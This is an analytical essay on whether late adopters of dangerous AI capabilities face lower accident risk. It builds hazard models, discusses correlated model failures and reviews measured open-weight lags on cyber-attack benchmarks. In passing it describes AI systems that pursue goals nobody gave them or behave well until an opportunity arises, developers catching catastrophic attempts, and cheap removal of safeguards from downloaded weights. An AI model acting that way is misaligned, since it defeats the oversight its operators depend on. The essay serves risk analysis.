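# Diffusion lag and the accident risk of late AI adopters

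## The argument that later adopters face less accident risk

New AI capabilities tend to appear first at one or two leading laboratories and reach other organisations later. Diffusion lag is the time between when the first actor gains a capability and when a later actor gains the same one. A capability here is a specific thing an AI system can do at a specific level, such as running a multi-step attack on a computer network without human help.

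According to the diffusion-lag argument, late adopters of a dangerous AI capability may face a much smaller accident risk than the first adopter did. By the time many companies, governments and laboratories have the capability, engineers know how it tends to fail, safeguards exist, and the rest of society has had time to prepare. The argument is a reply to the inference that the world gets more dangerous as more actors run such systems, since each one is another place where something can go catastrophically wrong.

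An accident is harm that the actor running the system did not intend. This includes mundane failures, such as an AI agent wiping a database while trying to tidy it, and harm from a system that pursues goals nobody gave it.

### Counting the holders

Suppose that N actors hold a dangerous capability and that each has the same chance p of causing a catastrophic accident over some period. One actor avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If what happens to one actor has no bearing on what happens to the others, all N avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

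1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, five actors produce a risk of 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. A hundred equally careful actors produce a risk of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The 1% is only an illustration, and it means little without a time period. The chance per actor per year is called the hazard. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may run, with 1% a month as the example. If five companies run exactly that risk for a year, that makes 60 company-months, and the same formula gives a combined risk of about 45%.

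The calculation assumes that p is equal for every actor and that the actors' accidents are independent. The diffusion-lag argument disputes the first assumption. The calculation still works without it, since one can multiply together a different chance of safety for each actor. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, do this in the base case of their model of competing AI developers. They also consider an alternative in which only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Overall risk is then an average of the developers' individual risks, weighted by each one's chance of winning, so a hundred developers at 1% each produce a total risk of 1% instead of 63%. The number of actors therefore matters only if those who adopt late, or lose the race, can still do catastrophic damage.

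Independence is shaky too. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for justifying the claim that an AI system is safe to deploy, contains the same formula, applied to n AI subsystems inside one deployment, and rejects it as naive. One reason is that developers may notice failed attempts and react. Suppose a developer shuts everything down the moment it catches one system competently attempting something catastrophic. A catastrophe then requires some attempt to succeed before the developer catches any. If the attempts are independent of one another, the probability of that, once attempts begin, is

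P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)]

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of being caught by the developer, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The total risk then never exceeds 10%, however many systems are running, whereas the naive formula gives a risk that approaches 100% as systems are added. This is a simple version of the diffusion-lag argument, but it assumes that a single developer watches every system and can switch them all off, which isn't the case when a hundred separate organisations run them.

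Dependence between actors can also increase the risk. *Safety Cases* describes many AI systems misbehaving at once, which leaves developers no time to tighten controls after the first failure. Organisations that run copies of one model face a similar risk because they share any flaws it has.

### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Most actors come to hold a given capability well after the first holder does.
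2. In the meantime, the first holders and outside researchers find its failure modes, meaning the recurring ways in which systems with that capability go wrong.
3. Developers build safeguards against those failure modes, the safeguards mature, and later holders take them up.
4. Defences spread through the rest of society, so that a system that does go wrong causes less harm.
5. Therefore p is lower for later holders than it was for the first.

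Premise 3 contains two claims, and one can be true without the other, because a safeguard described in a published paper doesn't protect adopters who fail to install it. Premise 4 is included because p is the chance of a catastrophe, not of a malfunction. A hospital that can fall back on paper records has a lower p even if its AI system is no more reliable. The conclusion compares later adopters with earlier ones, so even if p is lower for every newcomer, total risk can keep rising if newcomers arrive fast enough.

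The main reason to expect a lag is cost. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Their post summarises a longer paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which separates two consequences of cheaper computation. Under the "access effect", a given level of performance takes less investment each year, so more actors can reach it. Under the "performance effect", a given level of investment buys more performance each year, which helps big spenders too.

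In Heim and Pilz's illustration of the two effects over time, a large investor is first to reach dangerous capability X. By the time a smaller company with a moderate budget reaches X, the large investor has already reached capability Y, which is even more dangerous.

The main objection to the diffusion-lag argument is that frontier AI keeps advancing, so somebody always has a new capability that nobody understands yet, however well people come to understand the old ones.

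### A fixed capability and the frontier

The objection depends on the distinction between the frontier and a fixed capability. "The frontier" means the most capable systems at a given date, so it refers to different systems every year, while a fixed capability stays the same. The policy analyst Helen Toner uses this distinction to sort policies in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Watching a few very large training runs can show how quickly AI is advancing, but anyone worried about one particular ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the US power grid, has to deal with something that gets cheaper and more widely available every year.

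Premises 1 to 4 and their conclusion concern a fixed capability as it ages. They could be true of every capability while the overall danger from AI rose, because each new capability starts with its failure modes unknown and no safeguards tailored to it.

Gan gives the same split a mathematical form, using terms that go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. "State hazard" is the danger of keeping a model of a certain strength in operation, and it builds up with every month of use. "Step hazard" is the danger of advancing the frontier by training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with every unit of capability gained. A pause in frontier development stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues. On this accounting, a late adopter of an old capability adds state hazard but no step hazard, which is why one might worry less about late adopters.

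Gan's model also contains a counterpart to premise 3. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that scales down the hazard of every later AI model, and a fixed addition to that stock halves the hazard at a given capability and pace. The paper's conclusions depend on how much research each halving takes, which Gan acknowledges nobody has measured. Gan also models a single laboratory and leaves out its rival, so the model does not address whether knowledge passes from an organisation that learned something to one that did not. The diffusion-lag argument mainly needs to show that it does.

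### Who the later adopters are

"Later adopter" covers two kinds of organisation. A later developer trains or releases a system with a capability that others already had, such as a start-up that trains its own coding model two years behind the leaders. A later deployer starts using somebody else's system after many others have, such as a county hospital that rents a well-established model to handle its referrals.

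The hospital gets the builder's training methods and built-in safeguards along with the product, but it lacks experience of connecting such a system to its own records, permissions and staff. The start-up has to be willing to reproduce the safeguards itself, using whatever the leaders have published. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect some developers to release models without safeguards, partly because safeguards can make a product worse. They also expect developers' decisions to vary more as the number of developers grows. Reasoning about a typical later adopter can therefore mislead, because one very careless actor can contribute more risk than dozens of careful ones.

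The form of access also matters. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, where the provider can monitor it, update it, or cut off a customer. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights), run the model, and alter it. Heim and Pilz call the release of parameters irreversible.

Much of the difference in accident risk between hosted and downloaded models comes from how flaws are fixed. When a hosted model turns out to have a flaw, the provider can fix it for every customer at once, including those who never heard of the problem. A downloaded copy keeps the flaw until whoever runs it notices and replaces the copy. Bernardi and colleagues add that small teams with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove many of its safeguards. This is mainly a misuse risk, but someone who retrains a model for an innocent purpose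 could also weaken its safeguards. Hosting a model does not guarantee that it will stay under the provider's control, because weights can leak. Somebody posted Meta's Llama model online a week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request.

So two organisations that acquire the same capability on the same day may have quite different values of p, and the age of the capability explains only part of each value.

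### An argument borrowed from misuse

The best-known versions of this argument are about misuse, meaning harm that the user intends. Toner, whose post is the clearest example, calls the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare for hackers and bioterrorists. She says explicitly that her post is not about loss of control over AI systems themselves. She is much less confident that adaptation would work there, because societies have long experience with people misusing new tools but none with machines more capable than people.

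Bernardi and colleagues define misuse as harm that somebody actively intends, and accident as use with a worrying likelihood of unintended harm. Two of their three worked examples, election manipulation and terrorist attacks on infrastructure, are misuse. The third is the gradual handover of important decisions to AI systems, which can happen without anybody meaning harm. They use all three to show how to brainstorm responses, and don't claim that the responses would succeed. Heim and Pilz mention accidents in only half a sentence, where they say accidents become *more* likely as capabilities spread.

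Applying the argument to accidents therefore needs its own support, and some premises apply better than others. Premise 1 applies unchanged, because a capability spreads at the same speed however people then use it. Premise 3 may even be stronger for accidents, because an organisation that fears an accident would like the safeguards to work, provided they aren't too burdensome, whereas a terrorist wants them gone.

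Premise 4 only partly carries over to accidents. A well-patched network resists intrusion by either a criminal or a runaway AI agent. The threat of punishment, which Bernardi and colleagues list among their ways of discouraging harmful use, cannot deter an outcome that nobody chose, although liability for negligence might make operators more careful. Premise 2 carries over least well. Ordinary software faults show up in ordinary use, but a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise might show no problems during the entire lag. This is the sort of case that makes Toner hesitate.

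At least one early version of this argument was written with accidents in mind. Geist and Lohn (2018), in a RAND paper on AI and nuclear security, report that their workshop participants agreed the danger would be greatest immediately after AI enables a new capability, such as tracking an enemy's missile launchers or advising leaders on escalation. Errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely during this "break-in period", and the participants expected the risk to fall as the technology became more reliable and its limits better known. This is expert opinion about military systems, not supported by accident data. It also assumes that the capabilities emerge in peacetime, when there is time to keep improving them before anybody relies on them. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) draws on the same passage and adds that intense competition over security can push states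 to deploy before the break-in period is over.

The phrase is also ambiguous. If the technology has a single break-in period, late adopters start after it has ended and benefit from earlier adopters' mistakes. If each organisation has to go through its own break-in period, adopting late reduces accident risk much less.

Some writers expect p to rise as capabilities spread. *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the US military and published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the bluntest statement of this view. It argues that new technology spreads soon after its invention and gives destructive power to others, whose safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded than America's. Deterrence does not help, because it reduces attacks but not accidents. The claim is compatible with premises 1 to 4. A capability can get safer with age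 for any given holder while later holders are worse at safety than earlier ones, and p for the next newcomer depends on which change is larger. CNAS does not try to quantify this, and concedes that nobody can reliably estimate the risks.

Jensen and colleagues point out that a newcomer may also change the p of the actors already there. In their model, developers divide computing power between safety and performance. If better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, subsidies that help a laggard catch up with the leader backfire, because close rivals cut corners on safety to stay ahead. A later developer that stays well behind puts little of this pressure on the leader, but one that closes the gap may add to the total risk even if its own systems never fail.

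## When falling risk per actor outweighs a growing number of actors

We can check the diffusion-lag argument by replacing the constant p with a hazard that depends on the capability's age, a, measured in years since the first holder acquired it. N(a) is the number of holders at age a, and h(a) is the chance per holder per year of a catastrophic accident at that age. The holders' combined risk is N(a)h(a) per year, so ten holders at 0.2% each have a combined risk of about 2% a year.

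AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, observes that discussions of risk management often focus on individual companies, although society accepts the risk from all of them collectively. To get the collective risk, add up N(a)h(a) over the capability's life until some age T:

L = ∫ N(a) h(a) da, from a = 0 to a = T

L is the expected number of catastrophes by age T. It is an average, so it can exceed 1. To turn it into a probability, cut the period into very short slices of length Δ. The chance that nothing happens in one slice is 1 − N(a)h(a)Δ, which for a short slice is almost exactly e^(−N(a)h(a)Δ). If the holders' accidents are independent, the chance that nothing happens in any slice is the product of all these terms, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The chance of no catastrophe is therefore e^(−L), and the chance of at least one is

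1 − e^(−L)

Reliability engineers use the same formula for pumps and memory chips. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, calls the quantity in the exponent the cumulative hazard. As a check, five companies that each carry a 1% monthly risk for a year have an L of 0.6, which gives a probability of 45%, as before.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) models the case where the risk per actor is constant. E independent parties can each end a civilisation, and each has a fixed yearly chance P of doing so, whether through misuse or by accident. If E stays constant, the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. If E grows by only 1% a year, a median of 600 years shrinks to about 190. Sotos mentions that P could also vary over time but keeps it fixed in the calculations, whereas the diffusion-lag argument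 is about the case where P falls.

### Growth against decay

Suppose the number of holders starts at N0 and grows at a steady proportional rate g, while the hazard starts at h0 and decays at a steady proportional rate d:

N(a) = N0 e^(ga) and h(a) = h0 e^(−da)

Their product is N0 h0 e^(−(d − g)a). Whether the combined hazard rises or falls depends only on which rate is larger. Adding it up to age T gives

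L = N0 h0 × (1 − e^(−(d − g)T)) / (d − g)

If d is greater than g, the exponential term shrinks towards zero as T grows, and L levels off at N0 h0/(d − g). If the two rates are equal, L rises by the same amount every year. If g is greater, L rises by more each year. Total risk therefore stays finite under endless growth only if the hazard per holder halves in less time than the number of holders takes to double.

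Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, derive a similar condition for civilisation as a whole. Long-term survival has a probability above zero only if cumulative risk is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero quickly enough. A falling hazard on its own is therefore weak evidence of safety. In one of their examples, technology multiplies the danger by (1 + t)^k, where t is time, while independent safety measures divide it by (1 + t)². Cumulative risk is finite if k is below 1. If k is between 1 and 2, the hazard still falls every year, but cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain.

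### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Three laboratories are the first holders, the number of holders doubles every six months, and h0 is 0.5% per holder per year. After three years there are 192 holders, with a combined exposure of about 136 holder-years. If the hazard never falls, L is 136 × 0.005, or 0.68, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 49%.

| Hazard per holder | Chance of catastrophe within 3 years (192 holders) | Within 5 years (3,072 holders) |
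|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% a year | 49% | over 99.9% |
| Halves every year | 14% | 49% |
| Halves every four months | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Halves every four months, down to a floor of 0.01% | 3% | 21% |

If each holder's hazard halves every year, a holder after three years is eight times safer than the first holders were. But the number of holders quadruples each year, so the combined hazard still doubles annually and the improvement only postpones the danger. If each holder's hazard instead halves every four months, it falls eightfold in a year, which outweighs the fourfold growth in holders. The combined hazard then halves annually, and the total chance of catastrophe never exceeds about 2.1%.

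A finite total can still be large. If the hazard halved every five and a half months, it would only just satisfy the condition, and the eventual chance would be about 11%.

Even when the condition fails, catastrophe is less likely than the algebra suggests, because the number of holders cannot grow exponentially forever. Sotos calls his own growth model nonsensical over long periods for this reason. The condition therefore matters most while a capability is still spreading. If the number of holders stops growing at 192 after three years while the hazard keeps halving every year, the eventual chance of catastrophe is about 28%, which is high but far from certain.

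### The hazard floor

In the first three rows of the table, the hazard either stays constant or decays towards zero. Real equipment tends to do neither. NIST describes failure rates that start high, drop during an early period, and then level off at what engineers call the intrinsic failure rate, where most systems spend most of their lives. The counterpart here is a hazard floor, the part of the hazard that remains however old the capability is. If the floor is m, the hazard becomes

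h(a) = m + (h0 − m) e^(−da)

Setting the floor m at 0.01% a year, one fiftieth of the starting hazard, adds about one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe over the first three years. By the end of the fifth year, the chance is 21%, compared with 2% without the floor.

The combined hazard eventually rises because the floor doesn't shrink while the number of holders keeps growing. The removable part of the risk falls faster than the number of holders grows, so its total contribution shrinks, but the floor's contribution, m × N(a), doubles every six months along with the number of holders. In the example, the combined hazard falls from 1.5% to 0.8% a year over about 18 months, and anyone who looked only at that period would conclude that diffusion was safe. The hazard then rises to 2% a year at age three and 31% a year at age five.

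If the number of holders stopped at 192, the floor would add an accident risk of about 1.9% a year for as long as they used the capability. With any floor above zero, L has no upper limit unless holders give up the capability or something better replaces it.

Hazard can have a floor even if every fault can be fixed, because h(a) is an average over all holders and some may never improve. The average would level off at 0.01% if 49 out of 50 holders kept improving and the other stayed at 0.5% forever. In the four-month case without a floor, a typical holder's hazard after three years is about 0.001% a year. A single holder still at the original 0.5% would contribute more than twice as much risk as the other 191 combined. Total risk in this calculation therefore depends less on how safe the typical late adopter becomes than on how many late adopters never improve.

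### Who carries the risk

In the favourable case, the hazard halves every four months and has no floor. Half of all the risk the capability will ever pose falls in its first year, when there are between 3 and 12 holders. Another quarter falls in the second year and an eighth in the third.

The total risk over the capability's whole life can also be divided by holder. The first three laboratories to have the capability account for a third of it, and the nine that join during the first year account for another third. Everyone who joins later accounts for the last third, whether that is dozens of organisations or thousands.

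Adopting late therefore protects the latecomers, since an organisation that joins after three years runs 1/512 of the hazard that the first holders ran on their first day. The delay doesn't reduce the world's risk during the early phase, because the first holders adopt without any delay. Preventing everyone else from ever acquiring the capability would avert two thirds of the total risk, but most of that reduction would come from stopping the earliest followers. Keeping out those who would join after three years would avert only about 8%.

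In the less favourable cases, most of the risk comes late rather than early. If the risk per actor only halves each year, more than half of the total risk over three years falls in the third year, and most of the total comes from the many late adopters.

All of this assumes that the hazard depends only on the capability's age, so that a newcomer on its first day is as safe as a laboratory with three years' practice. Suppose instead that each organisation's hazard starts at 0.5% on the day it joins and halves every four months. Organisations learn just as quickly as before, but newcomers no longer inherit what others have learned. Because there are always many beginners, the combined hazard soon grows as fast as the number of holders, and the chance of catastrophe within three years is about 24% instead of 1.9%.

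### Holders who fail together

The formula 1 − e^(−L) assumes that accidents are independent, but holders who rent the same model or build on the same software tool can have the same accident on the same day from a shared cause.

If all the holders in the constant-hazard case run one model, with a flaw that causes an accident for every holder or for none, the expected number of accidents is still 0.68, but the accidents happen together. The chance of any accident within three years drops from 49% to 1.5%, because 192 holders with one shared flaw amount to a single actor for this purpose. Sharing a model therefore makes the world safer if one accident is enough to end everything.

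The answer changes if society can absorb single accidents but not simultaneous ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 hospitals each have a 0.1% chance per week of losing their AI system, and that disaster results only if at least ten lose it in the same week. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster in any week is less than one in ten thousand trillion. If a shared flaw makes all 100 fail together, the chance is 0.1% a week, or about 5% a year. Measuring the hazard one holder at a time leaves out this risk, so L needs an extra term for common causes.

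Using different suppliers gives only limited protection against shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often language models choose the same wrong answer, and found highly correlated errors in all three datasets. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company or with the same base architecture. They were also more correlated between more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures. This complicates the diffusion-lag argument, because the progress that makes each model more reliable may also make the remaining failures more alike.

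There is similar evidence from software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

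*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture as causes. These correlations probably overstate the problem. Even models with nothing in common would have correlated errors, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

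Given these experiments, it is unsafe to treat the number of suppliers as the number of independent systems. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) draws this conclusion and recommends measuring how similarly the models behave. However, none of the experiments involved a catastrophic accident, and models that miss the same exam question may still fail differently when they control something important.

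Individually sensible choices can make accidents correlated across actors. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than a variety of noisier judgements, because the mistakes coincide. Similarly, a late adopter that picks the model with the best safety record lowers its own risk but becomes one more actor exposed to any remaining flaws in that model.

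Shared flaws can also help or hinder learning from accidents. If one holder's accident reveals a flaw that all the others have, the lesson applies to everyone, as the diffusion-lag argument requires. But this works only if one holder fails before the others, since a flaw that strikes all the copies at once gives no warning.

### Which numbers anyone can measure

The number of holders is the easiest quantity to estimate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations of training compute by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. It expected a steady 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, so models would accumulate above a fixed threshold while few would be near the frontier at any time. But training compute is only a proxy for capability, and a count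 of models leaves out the organisations that deploy them, so even N(a) is a rough estimate.

The starting hazard of 0.5% a year in the invented example is a guess. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses an example of 1% a month per company, which is about 24 times as high. That figure is an average for three frontier companies that, under strict regulation, develop AI able to outperform top human experts, and it rests on quantities the post describes as highly uncertain. L is proportional to h0, so with that starting hazard even the favourable four-month case gives a 37% chance of catastrophe within three years. US aviation rules, which the same post cites, limit the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight hour. An aircraft that flew non-stop for a year at that limit would run a risk of about 0.0009%, less than a tenth of the invented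 floor. A very low floor is therefore possible in a mature technology, although an air crash is a far smaller disaster than the ones at issue here.

Estimates of the decay rate are mostly assumptions too. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by 0.36, so the hazard halves about every eight months. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety research halves the hazard every 2.9 months. If the number of holders doubles every six months, the total hazard grows at the first rate and shrinks at the second. In the invented example, the chance of an accident is about 8% after three years and still climbing with the eight-month figure, but only 1% in total with Gan's. Gan fitted his figure to the AI Futures Project's judgements, and no laboratory devotes all its computing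 power to safety. Using either figure here also assumes that the knowledge reaches every holder.

Measured rates of improvement in engineering aren't encouraging. When a team tests a prototype, analyses each failure and fixes its cause, the failure rate usually falls as a power of accumulated running time. NIST gives the power as between 0.3 for a poor programme and 0.6 for one close to the state of the art. Ten times as much running time therefore cuts the failure rate to between a half and a quarter of what it was.

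If AI holders pooled all their experience and improved at this pace, the hazard would still fall too slowly to offset the growing number of holders. Experience eventually grows at the same rate g as the number of holders, so the hazard decays at only 0.3g to 0.6g. Learning from use alone would therefore slow the growth of total risk but never cap it. Capping it would also take improvements that don't depend on use, such as research, testing before release, or better defences. This is an analogy from hardware, and AI may not follow it. For cases where the power law fits poorly, NIST also describes an exponential model in which the expected number of failures levels off.

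The floor is the hardest number to estimate, because it can be measured only after the early failures have stopped. NIST describes a paradox in which a very reliable product rarely fails, so testers see few of the failures they need to show how reliable it is. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures and very little on the number of units running.

Suppose the invented example's 136 holder-years passed without a catastrophe. The usual 95% upper limit on the average hazard would be 2.2% a year, more than four times the starting hazard of 0.5%. Even if nobody had learned anything and the hazard had stayed at 0.5%, the chance of such a clean record would have been 51%. When failures are too rare to measure directly, engineers test equipment under much harsher conditions than normal use, so that it fails more often, and then need a separate model to convert the results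 into a failure rate for normal use. Estimating h(a) from minor AI incidents or adversarial tests requires the same kind of conversion.

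## How many months separate first holders from later ones

The diffusion-lag argument assumes that most actors get a capability well after the first holder does. Researchers usually test this by comparing closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, with open-weight ones. They choose a benchmark and a score, then measure the time between the first closed model reaching that score and the first open-weight model reaching it.

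The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, on a general index of ability, so Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts its lag at 64 days. No open-weight model had beaten it by 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows daily until the next good open-weight release, figures taken on release days show it at its smallest.

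An open-weight release matters because it lets anyone with enough hardware keep the capability permanently. Rival laboratories and the quickest deployers get it much sooner, and their lag can be close to zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both came out on 5 February 2026 and scored within a point of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many separate tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher two weeks later. A business that rents models can also start using a new one on the day it launches.

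Adopters who can't run the largest open-weight models wait longer than the open-weight figures suggest. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is about 1.56 terabytes, and one published set-up for running it lists 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model in the same comparison, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

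### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lag the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Its earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months. The gap averaged 8 points in the 2026 analysis (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and about 7 points in the earlier one.

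The word "significantly" shortens the average lag by two months. ECI scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148 to 159. Epoch's analysts therefore re-estimated all the scores many times on resampled test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those re-estimates, so a model that is probably somewhat worse can count as equal. If they had required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

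Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and leading laboratories don't always release their best models. A laboratory that holds a model back has the capability before the public release from which the gap is measured.

The measured lag can almost double depending on whether the tests are public or private. In an analysis of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 usable comparisons, open-weight models first reached given score thresholds 4 to 6 months after closed models on public tests and 8 to 10 months after them on private tests. Developers of open-weight models may be training towards the public tests, or failing to remove the questions from their training data. Part of the difference may also come from how the private tests are run, because testers who want to protect the questions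 often use outside hosting companies to run open-weight models, and these companies sometimes serve a slightly degraded version. Still, the work an organisation gives a model resembles an unseen test more than a published one, so the longer lag may be the better guide to what later holders can do.

Researchers also disagree about the trend. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that the lag is shrinking. Mozilla, which advocates open models, used data on the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It estimated that the lag is about 4.4 months, and that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

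Extrapolating the lag from a single index is risky. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. The average lag over 18 separate benchmarks showed no such trend, staying just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index from the same company. His figures for flagship models don't shrink steadily either: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to using one fixed set of benchmarks for the whole history, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era of models.

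### The lag in hacking

The diffusion-lag argument concerns particular dangerous skills, which a general index averages together with many others. Hacking is the best measured of the dangerous skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public analysis of the open-weight lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI was mainly worried about misuse, but its dates apply equally to accidents.

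One part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, eight normally required an expert with over ten years of experience, and the other 44 fell in between. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in each attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

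The other part tested whether models could carry out a whole attack unaided. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model even at its release.

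AISI concluded from these results that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025. The new range is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind than that on the simulated network.

The later models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Low prices don't change the lag, but they could make the number of holders rise faster after it ends.

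AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has few such networks. The network results also don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. The simulated networks had no defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. Most importantly, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

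### Catching up with Mythos Preview

Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, with its weights due by the 27th. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it jointly, and CAISI (2026) published the preliminary results on 23 July. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to write a working attack for each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the leading US models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

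It came closer on The Last Ones. The table lists its results alongside those of closed models, including the April figures from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

| Model | Date | Access | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete takeovers in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 | 0 |
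| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open-weight | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open-weight | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models | July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3's lag depends on which level of capability is compared. It reached an average of 16 steps almost six months after Claude Opus 4.6, and took over the network at least once in ten runs less than four months after Mythos Preview. It had not reached Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps or achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. The difference between Kimi K3's one takeover and Mythos Preview's three could easily be chance, since each model had only ten runs. But a newer version of Mythos Preview managed six takeovers in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

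Later measurements don't show an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on a version of the ECI for hacking. GLM-5.3 was in use by late August, so if the 6-7 month lag is counted back from its release, it matches closed models from February or earlier and falls short of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro has higher general scores, but Moonshot removed hacking material from its training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Its 64-day lag in general ability is therefore a poor guide to its hacking ability.

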